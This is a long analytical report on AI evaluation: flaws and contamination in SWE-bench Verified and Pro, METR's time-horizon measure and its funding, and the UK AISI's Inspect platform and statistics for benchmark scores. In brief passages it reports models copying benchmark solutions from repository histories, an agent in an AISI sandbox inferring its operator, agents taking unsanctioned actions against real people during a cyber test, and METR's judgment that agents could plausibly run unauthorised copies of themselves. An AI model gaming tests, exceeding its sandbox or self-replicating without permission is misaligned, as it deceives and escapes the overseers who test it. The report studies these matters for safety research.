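| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from start-ups | Private, with published scores |

All the open-source projects had "copyleft" licences, which generally oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped this would discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also gave models a written list of requirements and, where it mattered, the names the tests checked for. This directly addressed the pylint problem, five months before OpenAI's audit.

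Models did much worse on private commercial code. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public problems and 9.1% of the commercial ones. The commercial code may be harder, as Deng and colleagues believe, but models would also do worse on it if they had seen some of the public code before.

OpenAI's recommendation influenced people worried about AI risk as well as companies selling AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would follow developers to the new test, partly to "ground AI safety discussions". But a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, criticized the test the day after OpenAI recommended it. One participant in the discussion had audited the entire set, found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable and reported this to the project without getting a reply.

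OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, largely agreed with the critics. The best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though part of this may reflect better ways of running the models, since Deng and colleagues already list several results above 40% in 2025. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the set. Human engineers, five per problem, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

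If 30% of the problems were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. To reach 80.3%, models must have passed about a third of the broken problems. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, but even the human reviewers chose this as the most common fault for only 9.4% of the set. Models may have guessed or remembered the rest, or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

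### Patches that pass and would still be rejected

All three of OpenAI's reviews focused mostly on problems that were unfair to models. METR examined the opposite error in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who had written each one. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches.

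METR used this figure to allow for the maintainers' pickiness:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of problems with a patch that maintainers would merge}}{0.68}$$

A model with a raw score of 34% would therefore get 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Some rejected patches were merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the fault.

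METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after a review. It adds that better instructions might fix many of the faults, and that the newest model in the study dated from September 2025. METR found weak evidence that scores with maintainers were also rising more slowly, but this depended on which models it included.

Nobody required this study for a decision about a model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) places it within the organisation's work on how benchmark scores translate into real-world impact, so it counts as risk-motivated research. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, reached a similar standard for commercial reasons. It found that existing tests missed what frustrated its users, such as code that ignored unstated rules. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades models on criteria that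 open-source maintainers wrote to measure whether they would accept the code.

### What prompted each repair

The main reviews differed in how they chose the problems to examine, so their percentages are not directly comparable:

| Reviewers | Date | Problems examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 2024 | All 300 in SWE-bench Lite | 51 removed |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | 1,699 from the original set | 68.3% removed |
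| Brand and Denain | June 2025 | 40 unsolved problems in Verified | 14 invalid |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | 138 hard problems in Verified | At least 59.4% flawed |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | All 731 public problems in Pro | About 30% broken |

The case for safety as the motive is strongest for the first of OpenAI's repairs. The Preparedness Framework, then eight months old, gave the company a specific use for the result. OpenAI stated this reason at the time, and Olivia Watkins, who works on its evaluations, repeated it to Latent Space in 2026. This is close to the dated change in demand that Mowery and Rosenberg wanted to see. But the repair also doubled the published score of OpenAI's own model. A safety team worried about underestimating a model and a marketing team that wanted to promote it would have asked for the same corrections, so the repair cannot show which motive mattered more.

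The audit of February 2026 looks more like a response to competition. It began when progress stalled and GPT-5.2 solved problems that it should have failed. Watkins's interviewer joked that the companies were taking turns raising the record by 0.1 points. OpenAI concluded that the test no longer suited "frontier launches", though it also mentioned the framework. Rival models were ahead of OpenAI's on the test it recommended instead, so the decision was not simply self-serving.

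Scale, a commercial company, built SWE-bench Pro, and the benchmark's improvements addressed complaints from research and industry. Scale would probably have wanted a harder test with less contamination even if OpenAI had never written a safety policy.

Better models largely explain how OpenAI could audit Pro so thoroughly. The company says AI agents can now find flaws that were once too costly or impractical to find at scale. It withdrew its support for Pro after four and a half months, compared with 18 months for Verified. But better models do not explain why OpenAI wanted to audit Pro. The company says it needs valid results for decisions about safety and deployment. It was also about to launch GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same week, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

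### Why flaws survived 18 months of official use

Some of the flaws were hard to see in 2024. Watkins says reviewers can find faults in a problem much more easily when they can compare a capable agent's best attempt with the official solution. Models in 2024 produced few good solutions, so reviewers had to imagine which valid ones a test might reject.

The flaws also mattered less while scores were low. When GPT-4o failed two thirds of the problems in Verified, the 82 bad ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. At a score of 80.9%, they could account for most of a model's failures. Someone who only wanted to know whether a model was far from the medium risk level could have tolerated the error in 2024. In its two 2026 audits, OpenAI does not name any safety decision that the flaws changed.

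OpenAI's failure to address contamination is harder to excuse, because it had acknowledged the problem from the start. Karnofsky expected commitments to make evaluators guard against memorised answers as well as underestimates, but OpenAI spent heavily on correcting underestimates and did not address memorisation. A safety team can tolerate a score that is too high, because the error leads to extra caution, and a marketing team may well prefer one. Buyers and researchers had more reason to object, but they did not control the test.

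The standard remedy for contamination, withholding test material from participants, was also available. NIST had done this for decades, and Scale held back 858 of SWE-bench Pro's problems for the same reason. Yet the scores OpenAI tracked and recommended came from Pro's public set, which anyone could run. OpenAI had checked Pro for contamination before endorsing it, but it described no comparable review of whether the problems were fair, even though unfair problems were half of its case against SWE-bench Verified.

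By then, Watkins told Latent Space, OpenAI's safety staff had to move beyond SWE-bench and look at whether models could automate research. The people who compared and sold coding models therefore had the strongest reasons to maintain SWE-bench.

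## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by how long tasks take people

SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of short tasks. In March 2025 METR introduced a measure that can in principle cover tasks of any length. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR helped design the first company safety policies, but people now use the time horizon, its best-known measure, mostly to forecast how fast AI will improve.

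### From timed tasks to one number

METR starts by timing how long people take to do each task. It gives contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a tool for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips. It takes people about eight hours.

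When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long ($\sqrt{2 \times 8}$), not the five an ordinary average would give. If nobody finishes a task, a researcher estimates the time. The contractors start each task without background knowledge, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project might be much faster.

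The model then attempts each task several times. Each attempt either passes or fails, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because some tasks are similar, METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the influence of a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

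The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$. On a 30-minute task its odds are 4 to 1.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 18 hours | 10% |

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is 30 minutes for this model. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes.

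The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can keep working. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

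### A steady trend and unsteady figures

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), covered 13 models released from 2019 to 2025. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon had grown at a similar rate but was roughly five times shorter. Models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. In its announcement of the same title (2025), METR was fairly confident in a trend of one to four doublings a year. It wrote that if the trend lasted another two to four years, general-purpose agents would be able to do many kinds of week-long task.

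METR revised its estimates in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, fixed or removed tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and switched to testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131.

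Shortening the doubling time from 196 days to 131 means the horizon grows about 6.9-fold in a year instead of about 3.6-fold. Most of the change came from the new mix of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better overall, but admits that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and was now measuring something slightly different.

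METR was also running out of long tasks. The revised set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

That figure depended heavily on the choice of tasks. METR found that leaving out the tasks it had published would cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks. The gap came almost entirely from the model's high scores on a handful of AI research tasks, and METR thought those scores were probably genuine. That March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to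 20%.

By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But it had already found that AI agents inside the leading companies could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. Part of the evidence came from MirrorCode, a test METR had built with Epoch AI, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code.

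METR published a further update on 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks make the set more realistic, but someone has to judge the answers, so METR loses the cheap automatic scoring it relied on in 2025.

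### Good for forecasts, poor for thresholds

Outside analysts have found the growth rate much more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

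If METR's contractors were slow and a good programmer would take half as long on every task, a model with a measured horizon of four hours would have a true horizon of two, and its successor with a measured horizon of eight hours would have a true horizon of four. Both measurements would be too high, but the horizon would still have doubled. This reasoning would not hold if METR had given its harder tasks to its better contractors, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

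Even the direction of the error is unclear. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But according to METR's own analysis, its estimates of how long tasks take are noisy, so the tasks that look longest are probably shorter than they seem. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%.

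Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people two to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

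These problems matter less to forecasters, who mostly care about the trend. Someone applying a capability threshold needs to know how capable one particular model is, and the measure is worst at that. The 50% success rate is also an odd choice for that purpose. An AI system trying to escape human control might be able to try many times, so a safety team could reasonably worry about tasks at which it succeeds one time in ten. For the model in the table above, those tasks take a person 18 hours. An employer would care more about tasks that the model almost never gets wrong. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The 50% horizon is easier to estimate and works well enough for comparing models over time.

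Critics mostly object to what people infer from the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. The topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar material, even by accident. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

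*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This reflects worse on the forecasters than on METR, since the long horizons were extrapolations from a different index and METR had said from the start that models do worse on messy work.

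### From self-replication to forecasting

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, describes the team's role as finding out whether advanced models can acquire resources and copy themselves without human help. ARC Evals ran these kinds of tests on GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. No company had a frontier safety policy until six months after that release, so worry about losing control of AI was enough to start the work.

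Policy and testing then developed together. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, shows that ARC Evals announced its plan to become independent on 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic adopted its first policy. A week later, ARC Evals published its own case for such policies. That December, under its new name, METR offered a bounty for hard tasks to test AI agents on. In May 2024 it began hiring for a project on whether AI could do AI research, five months before Anthropic added a threshold for that ability. METR may have expected such a threshold, or its work may have encouraged one.

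By October 2024 METR's tests had an explicit governance purpose. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant to develop tests of how well AI systems act on their own, and to help companies and governments run them. The time horizon, published five months later, relied heavily on the tasks METR had collected in these years. Governance demand therefore probably influenced which abilities METR tested, and helped it pay skilled people to complete long tasks.

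The scale itself seems to have had a different purpose, which was forecasting. METR's longer tasks were far too hard for models from before 2023, so it added 66 very short ones, bringing the revised set to 228. This let it extend the trend back to GPT-2, a 2019 model that could only do tasks that take a person about two seconds. Nobody needed GPT-2's results to decide whether to release a model in 2025, but they were useful for forecasting because six years of data make a much better trend than two.

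The measure's later use fits this. In *Why donate?*, METR tells supporters that the research is "now central to forecasts" of when AI will transform the world. Cotra, who joined METR in early 2026, used the measure this way in January, when she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

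METR still uses the time horizon for safety work. It gives priority to testing models when the results will feed into an assessment of risks from AI acting on its own, though it also tests some out of curiosity. But its larger assessments now draw on much more than the horizon. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in a June 2026 METR progress report, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission, but could not hide a large operation of this kind from an active investigation. METR also thinks that, for the risk of AI systems acting against human intentions, regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of single models at release.

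Capability researchers already had most of what they needed to build such a measure. SWE-bench Verified came with estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer, but companies still reported a plain percentage. The curve METR fits resembles those that psychologists use to analyse human tests. By November 2026 OpenAI and Google had data on how long a research task their models could handle. These figures appeared well over a year after METR's paper, so they are evidence that companies find such a measure useful, but not that they developed it independently. Capability researchers would probably have arrived at something similar eventually, but they had less reason to spend money on timing people, since a percentage is enough to show that a new model beats an older one.

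### Who pays METR

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to METR.

METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, which would otherwise be a real expense. It also depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and internal data.

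A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. METR advises the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. This contract is the clearest example of governance demand in METR's accounts, but it is too small to explain the organisation's growth. The British institute's money is harder to classify, because a government can support research without needing a particular result.

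### Whether the commitments brought the money

Donations do not show why donors gave, and two people who helped direct money in this field disagree about the reasons. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and has evaluated grants to METR, debated the question with Karnofsky after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Habryka's account begins about three years earlier, when people worried about AI had to decide what to ask of governments and companies. He and others wanted to press governments to slow AI down directly. He argues that most of the field's resources, around 60% of its talent and funding by his estimate, instead went towards if-then commitments, with evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research supplying the "ifs". The case for commitments seemed central when he talked to people considering joining these groups and when he assessed grants to them.

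Karnofsky replied that the emphasis on evaluations came before the idea of if-then commitments, and that evaluations attracted more resources at almost every point. He added that evaluations had other benefits, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither evaluations nor if-then commitments. Habryka accepted that METR's evaluations came first but recalled, without much confidence, that they became fashionable only when the safety policies did.

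Habryka had also said that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around its policy. Karnofsky objected that much of that work would have made sense anyway, though the policy had given it an organising framework. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the proportion, and suggested that the policy was responsible for roughly 15% to 20% of the work at Anthropic. He did not withdraw his 60% estimate for the field as a whole.

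METR's founder, Beth Barnes, joined the discussion to dispute how much talent her organisation had absorbed. She said only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before they came. Another participant answered with a list of 13 staff members, most of whom had been involved in the field for years as students, researchers or grantmakers, and who would probably have worked on a related project if METR had not existed. Barnes went through the list and said most of them had never had a full-time technical safety job. Both could be right, since Barnes was counting previous jobs of that kind and the other participant was counting any involvement in the field. But the list suggests that concern about AI risk brought many of these people to METR, whether or not company policies also did.

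The dates of grants and calls for proposals provide a partial check on these memories:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 after ARC Evals has tested it |
| September 2023 | Anthropic adopts the first frontier safety policy; ARC Evals announces that it will become independent |
| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy invites proposals for benchmarks of AI agents |
| October 2024 | METR announces its Audacious Project grant |
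| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy closes a second call, for better capability evaluations |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause |
| August 2026 | METR reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months |

The 2023 call from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, covered more than catastrophic risks. The British and American government institutes later used at least two of the resulting benchmarks, one in biology and one in cybersecurity, to help test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The call came only two months after Anthropic's policy, so the order of events is weak evidence about whether the policy prompted it.

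The second call supports Habryka more directly. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* presents if-then commitments as a prominent example of policies that rely on accurate evaluations, and expresses concern that the methods are not mature enough for this role. It asks for tests that follow from a specific threat model and are hard enough that a high score would be strong evidence of danger. It suggests that the best tasks might take world-class experts days. Open Philanthropy has a budget and wants particular improvements because decisions will depend on them, which makes this governance demand by the standard that Mowery and Rosenberg set for innovation. It also wants the improvements that Karnofsky expected commitments to encourage, including better elicitation and protection against contamination.

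However, the call is not independent evidence for Karnofsky's theory, because he co-founded Open Philanthropy and its list of dangerous capabilities draws on his work. METR's public list of supporters also doesn't name the foundation, so the call is better evidence about the wider field than about METR.

METR's fundraising in 2026 fits Karnofsky's side of the argument better. If donors had mainly wanted evaluations to trigger pauses, their interest should have fallen when Anthropic dropped its promise. Instead, METR raised $71 million in commitments over roughly the next six months, for work that included tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development, testing how companies monitor their agents and investigating incidents. Habryka could answer that the policies had already given METR its staff and reputation, which it then put to other uses. Growing alarm about AI could also have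 brought in the money regardless of the policies.

The time horizon is best described as risk-motivated research. People who feared losing control of AI began the testing before there were policies, donors paid for most of it, and METR designed the scale to measure a trend that no rule required anyone to track. Governance demand probably helped fund the hard tasks used in the measurement. Ordinary research incentives seem to have contributed mainly the statistics.

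Karnofsky's mechanism instead predicts a test built to show whether a model is near a particular threshold. When METR faced that question at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it based its published estimate on an index of ordinary benchmarks.

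## The UK AI Security Institute's testing software and statistical methods

When METR revised its time horizon estimates in January 2026, it also switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, which came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes AISI's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. According to its director's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), AISI had tested more than 30 leading models by then. Companies give AISI access voluntarily, without a binding law requiring it. But because AISI is a government programme that has to produce results about particular models, it is a good place to look for methods that only governance would have produced.

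### How Inspect works

Someone who writes a test in Inspect supplies a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the tasks and usually the right answers. The solver is the procedure for attempting each task, which may be a single question or a long loop in which the model uses tools and sees the results. The scorer marks the outcome by comparing it with the stored answer or having another model grade it. Because the parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on another company's model, or try a better solver and see how much the score rises.

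In AISI's hacking exercises, for example, the model must find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, in a computer system. The solver gives the model a Linux machine with a command line, a Python tool and programs for reverse-engineering software. This machine is a sandbox, an isolated environment that should stop the model from affecting any other computer. The model keeps working until it submits the right flag or uses up its allowance of text, and the scorer only has to check the flag.

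Isolation has proved difficult. According to AISI's *Blog*, in April 2026 an agent inside one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Later that year AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. In October it described the security changes it had made since.

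### What earlier tools already did

AISI posted about Inspect in April 2024, and the UK government officially announced it that May in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. The government called Inspect the first AI safety testing platform from a state-backed body to be released for wider use, though it was far from the first shared testing software.

| Tool | Builder | Date | Main purpose |
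|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI, an open-source research group | By 2021 | To run many research benchmarks on any language model in the same way |
| HELM | Stanford University | 2022 | To compare models on accuracy and on other qualities, such as bias |
| OpenAI Evals | OpenAI | 2023 | To let staff and outside developers write tests for models |
| Vivaria | METR | 2023 | To run AI agents on long tasks and record what they do |
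| Inspect | AISI | 2024 | To test leading models, including agents, for abilities that may pose risks |

Developers had built common interfaces, stored datasets and automatic scoring before Inspect, without needing a safety rule to prompt them. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, credited open research, naming two EleutherAI projects, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, among Inspect's inspirations and calling Inspect "our effort to contribute back", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Unveils Platform to Accelerate Safe AI Development*.

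The first three tools mostly sent a model questions and marked the answers. Vivaria, which came from risk-motivated research, added the ability to run agents. AISI contributed a single tool that handled both kinds of test for any developer's model, and a paid team kept improving it for outside users.

### Why other testers switched

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had spent a year building its own software and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it dropped that software in favour of AISI's Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* acknowledges that moving the old tests could take weeks, that new features might arrive more slowly, and that Apollo disliked some of Inspect's design. But Apollo expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that would have taken Apollo months to build. Converting its tests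 into the formats its partners used had also been painful. Apollo also valued the support from AISI's developers, who often answered complex questions within hours and had many requested features working by the next morning.

METR took longer to switch from Vivaria to Inspect, and it ran five models on the same tasks with both systems to compare them. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. Both models did significantly better on Vivaria, and METR thinks this was probably because they were sensitive to the prompts and code around them. On METR's revised task set, the gap almost vanished, with o3 at 116 minutes on one system and 119 on the other. Two organisations using different software can therefore get different results for the same model. Sharing one tool removes that problem, but an error in the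 tool could then affect everyone's results.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, also runs its evaluations on Inspect. Inspect had just over 50 outside contributors in November 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026, when AISI published a guide to the rest of its testing infrastructure. The guide covers tasks such as running untrusted code and auditing calls to AI companies. AISI says every team that attempts serious evaluation has had to build this infrastructure from scratch.

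METR and Apollo are evidence for that claim, since each had built its own system before adopting Inspect. They also show that people worried about AI risk would have had software for testing agents without any government's help, but lacked a reason to maintain it for everyone else.

### Who pays for the upkeep

Researchers get much more credit for publishing a benchmark than for maintaining its code. AISI tried to address this with Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests that it launched in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, explained that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and meant that nobody reviewed the code. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* lists SWE-bench among the tests that anyone could now run with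 a single command.

The collection grew from dozens of tests to more than 90 by September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026, but funding did not keep up. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal to donors from autumn 2025, reports that AISI had been paying Arcadia to manage the collection since January. Arcadia asked to double its capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but budget limits and a new tax requirement cut it to 1.2. The contract for September to November was worth £53,000, and Arcadia asked donors for another $50,000 to cover the gap.

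Staff at AISI and CAISI had complained to Arcadia about tests that crashed, tests that failed without anyone noticing, and code they did not trust without checking it themselves. Arcadia said these problems arose because researchers do not design their benchmarks for high-stakes uses, such as testing a model before release, and because there are "insufficient incentives" for the slow work of quality control. The donors who responded included Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, and Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research. Hobbhahn thought a large funder should give the project hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

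This is some of the best evidence in the cases that a contribution depended on governance. AISI needed the tests to work on every new model, so it paid for maintenance, which does little for an academic career. Public money was not strictly necessary for a shared tool, since EleutherAI had maintained its harness without government support. And although AISI relied on these tests, it funded less than half the staff that Arcadia said it needed.

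### How uncertain a score is

A benchmark score is an estimate, because a different set of similar questions would have given a slightly different result. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In about 95% of such tests, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true success rate, the rate it would have on an endless supply of similar questions. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so it is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. SWE-bench Verified has 500 questions, and companies used to announce new records on it that were less than a point above the previous ones. A score of 10 out of 20 tasks has a standard error of 11.2 points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to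 72%.

The formula is much older than AI, and several groups had applied it or something similar to language models by 2024. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives two examples, Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. OpenAI Evals estimated standard errors by repeatedly resampling the results, and Inspect calculated them automatically. Inspect was the only one of these four that came from a government. But when Bean and colleagues reviewed conference benchmarks, they found that most researchers left error bars out.

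Evan Miller works at Anthropic, which already had a safety policy, but the paper opens with the example of choosing between two models for coding and mathematical work, which doesn't depend on a capability threshold. Miller borrowed most of the methods from economics and other social sciences, and the main contribution was to explain to AI researchers which ones they needed.

### Clustered questions and paired comparisons

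The simple formula assumes that each question is independent of the others, which is often untrue. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong, so the questions contain less information than their number suggests. Miller's remedy amounts to totalling how far the scores in each group lie above or below the average, and then squaring the totals:

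$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2} \qquad \text{with} \qquad D_g = \sum_{k \text{ in } g} (x_k - \bar{x})$$

Here $x_k$ is the score on question $k$, $\bar{x}$ is the average score and $D_g$ is the total for group $g$. If the scores within a group are unrelated, highs and lows partly cancel, and the result is close to the simple standard error. If they rise and fall together, the totals grow and so does the standard error. On DROP, the correction raised one Anthropic model's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error.

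Comparing two models has the opposite problem, since the obvious method makes the uncertainty look too large. Both models usually answer the same questions and find many of the same ones hard. If an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, the gap between them may barely change. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference question by question. The standard error of the gap between models A and B is then

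$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. Take two models that both score around 80% on the same 500 questions. If their scores were unrelated, a gap would have to exceed 5 points to be statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.5, 3.5 points would be enough. The improvement costs nothing, but companies have to publish question-level results, or at least the correlation, before outsiders can use it.

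Miller also shows how to calculate in advance whether a test has enough questions. Under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and few tests of dangerous capabilities have that many.

Others reached similar conclusions with no evident interest in governance. Card and colleagues wrote about statistical power in language research in 2020. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk by a statistician, calls Miller's approach correct but "very myopic", because statistical models in use for about half a century handle nearly all the same problems and more. *evalci* (2026) introduces a free program for comparing models and says that every routine in it is decades old. On a public leaderboard, the program found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. This parallel work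 makes it hard to argue that AI evaluations would not have reported error bars without governance.

### Small samples and the HiBayES model

A single attempt at one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, so an AISI test may produce fewer than 20 results, a problem that leaderboards mostly avoid. Miller's formulas rely on large samples, and Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) warn in *HiBayES* that these formulas become unreliable below about 20 to 30 results per group. They propose a hierarchical Bayesian model instead, which estimates an AI model's ability on every group of tasks at once and uses the results from each group to inform the estimates for the others.

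A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a model has a score of $s$ on one group of tasks and an average of $m$ across all groups. The estimate for that group is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat{p} = w s + (1-w)m \qquad \text{with} \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

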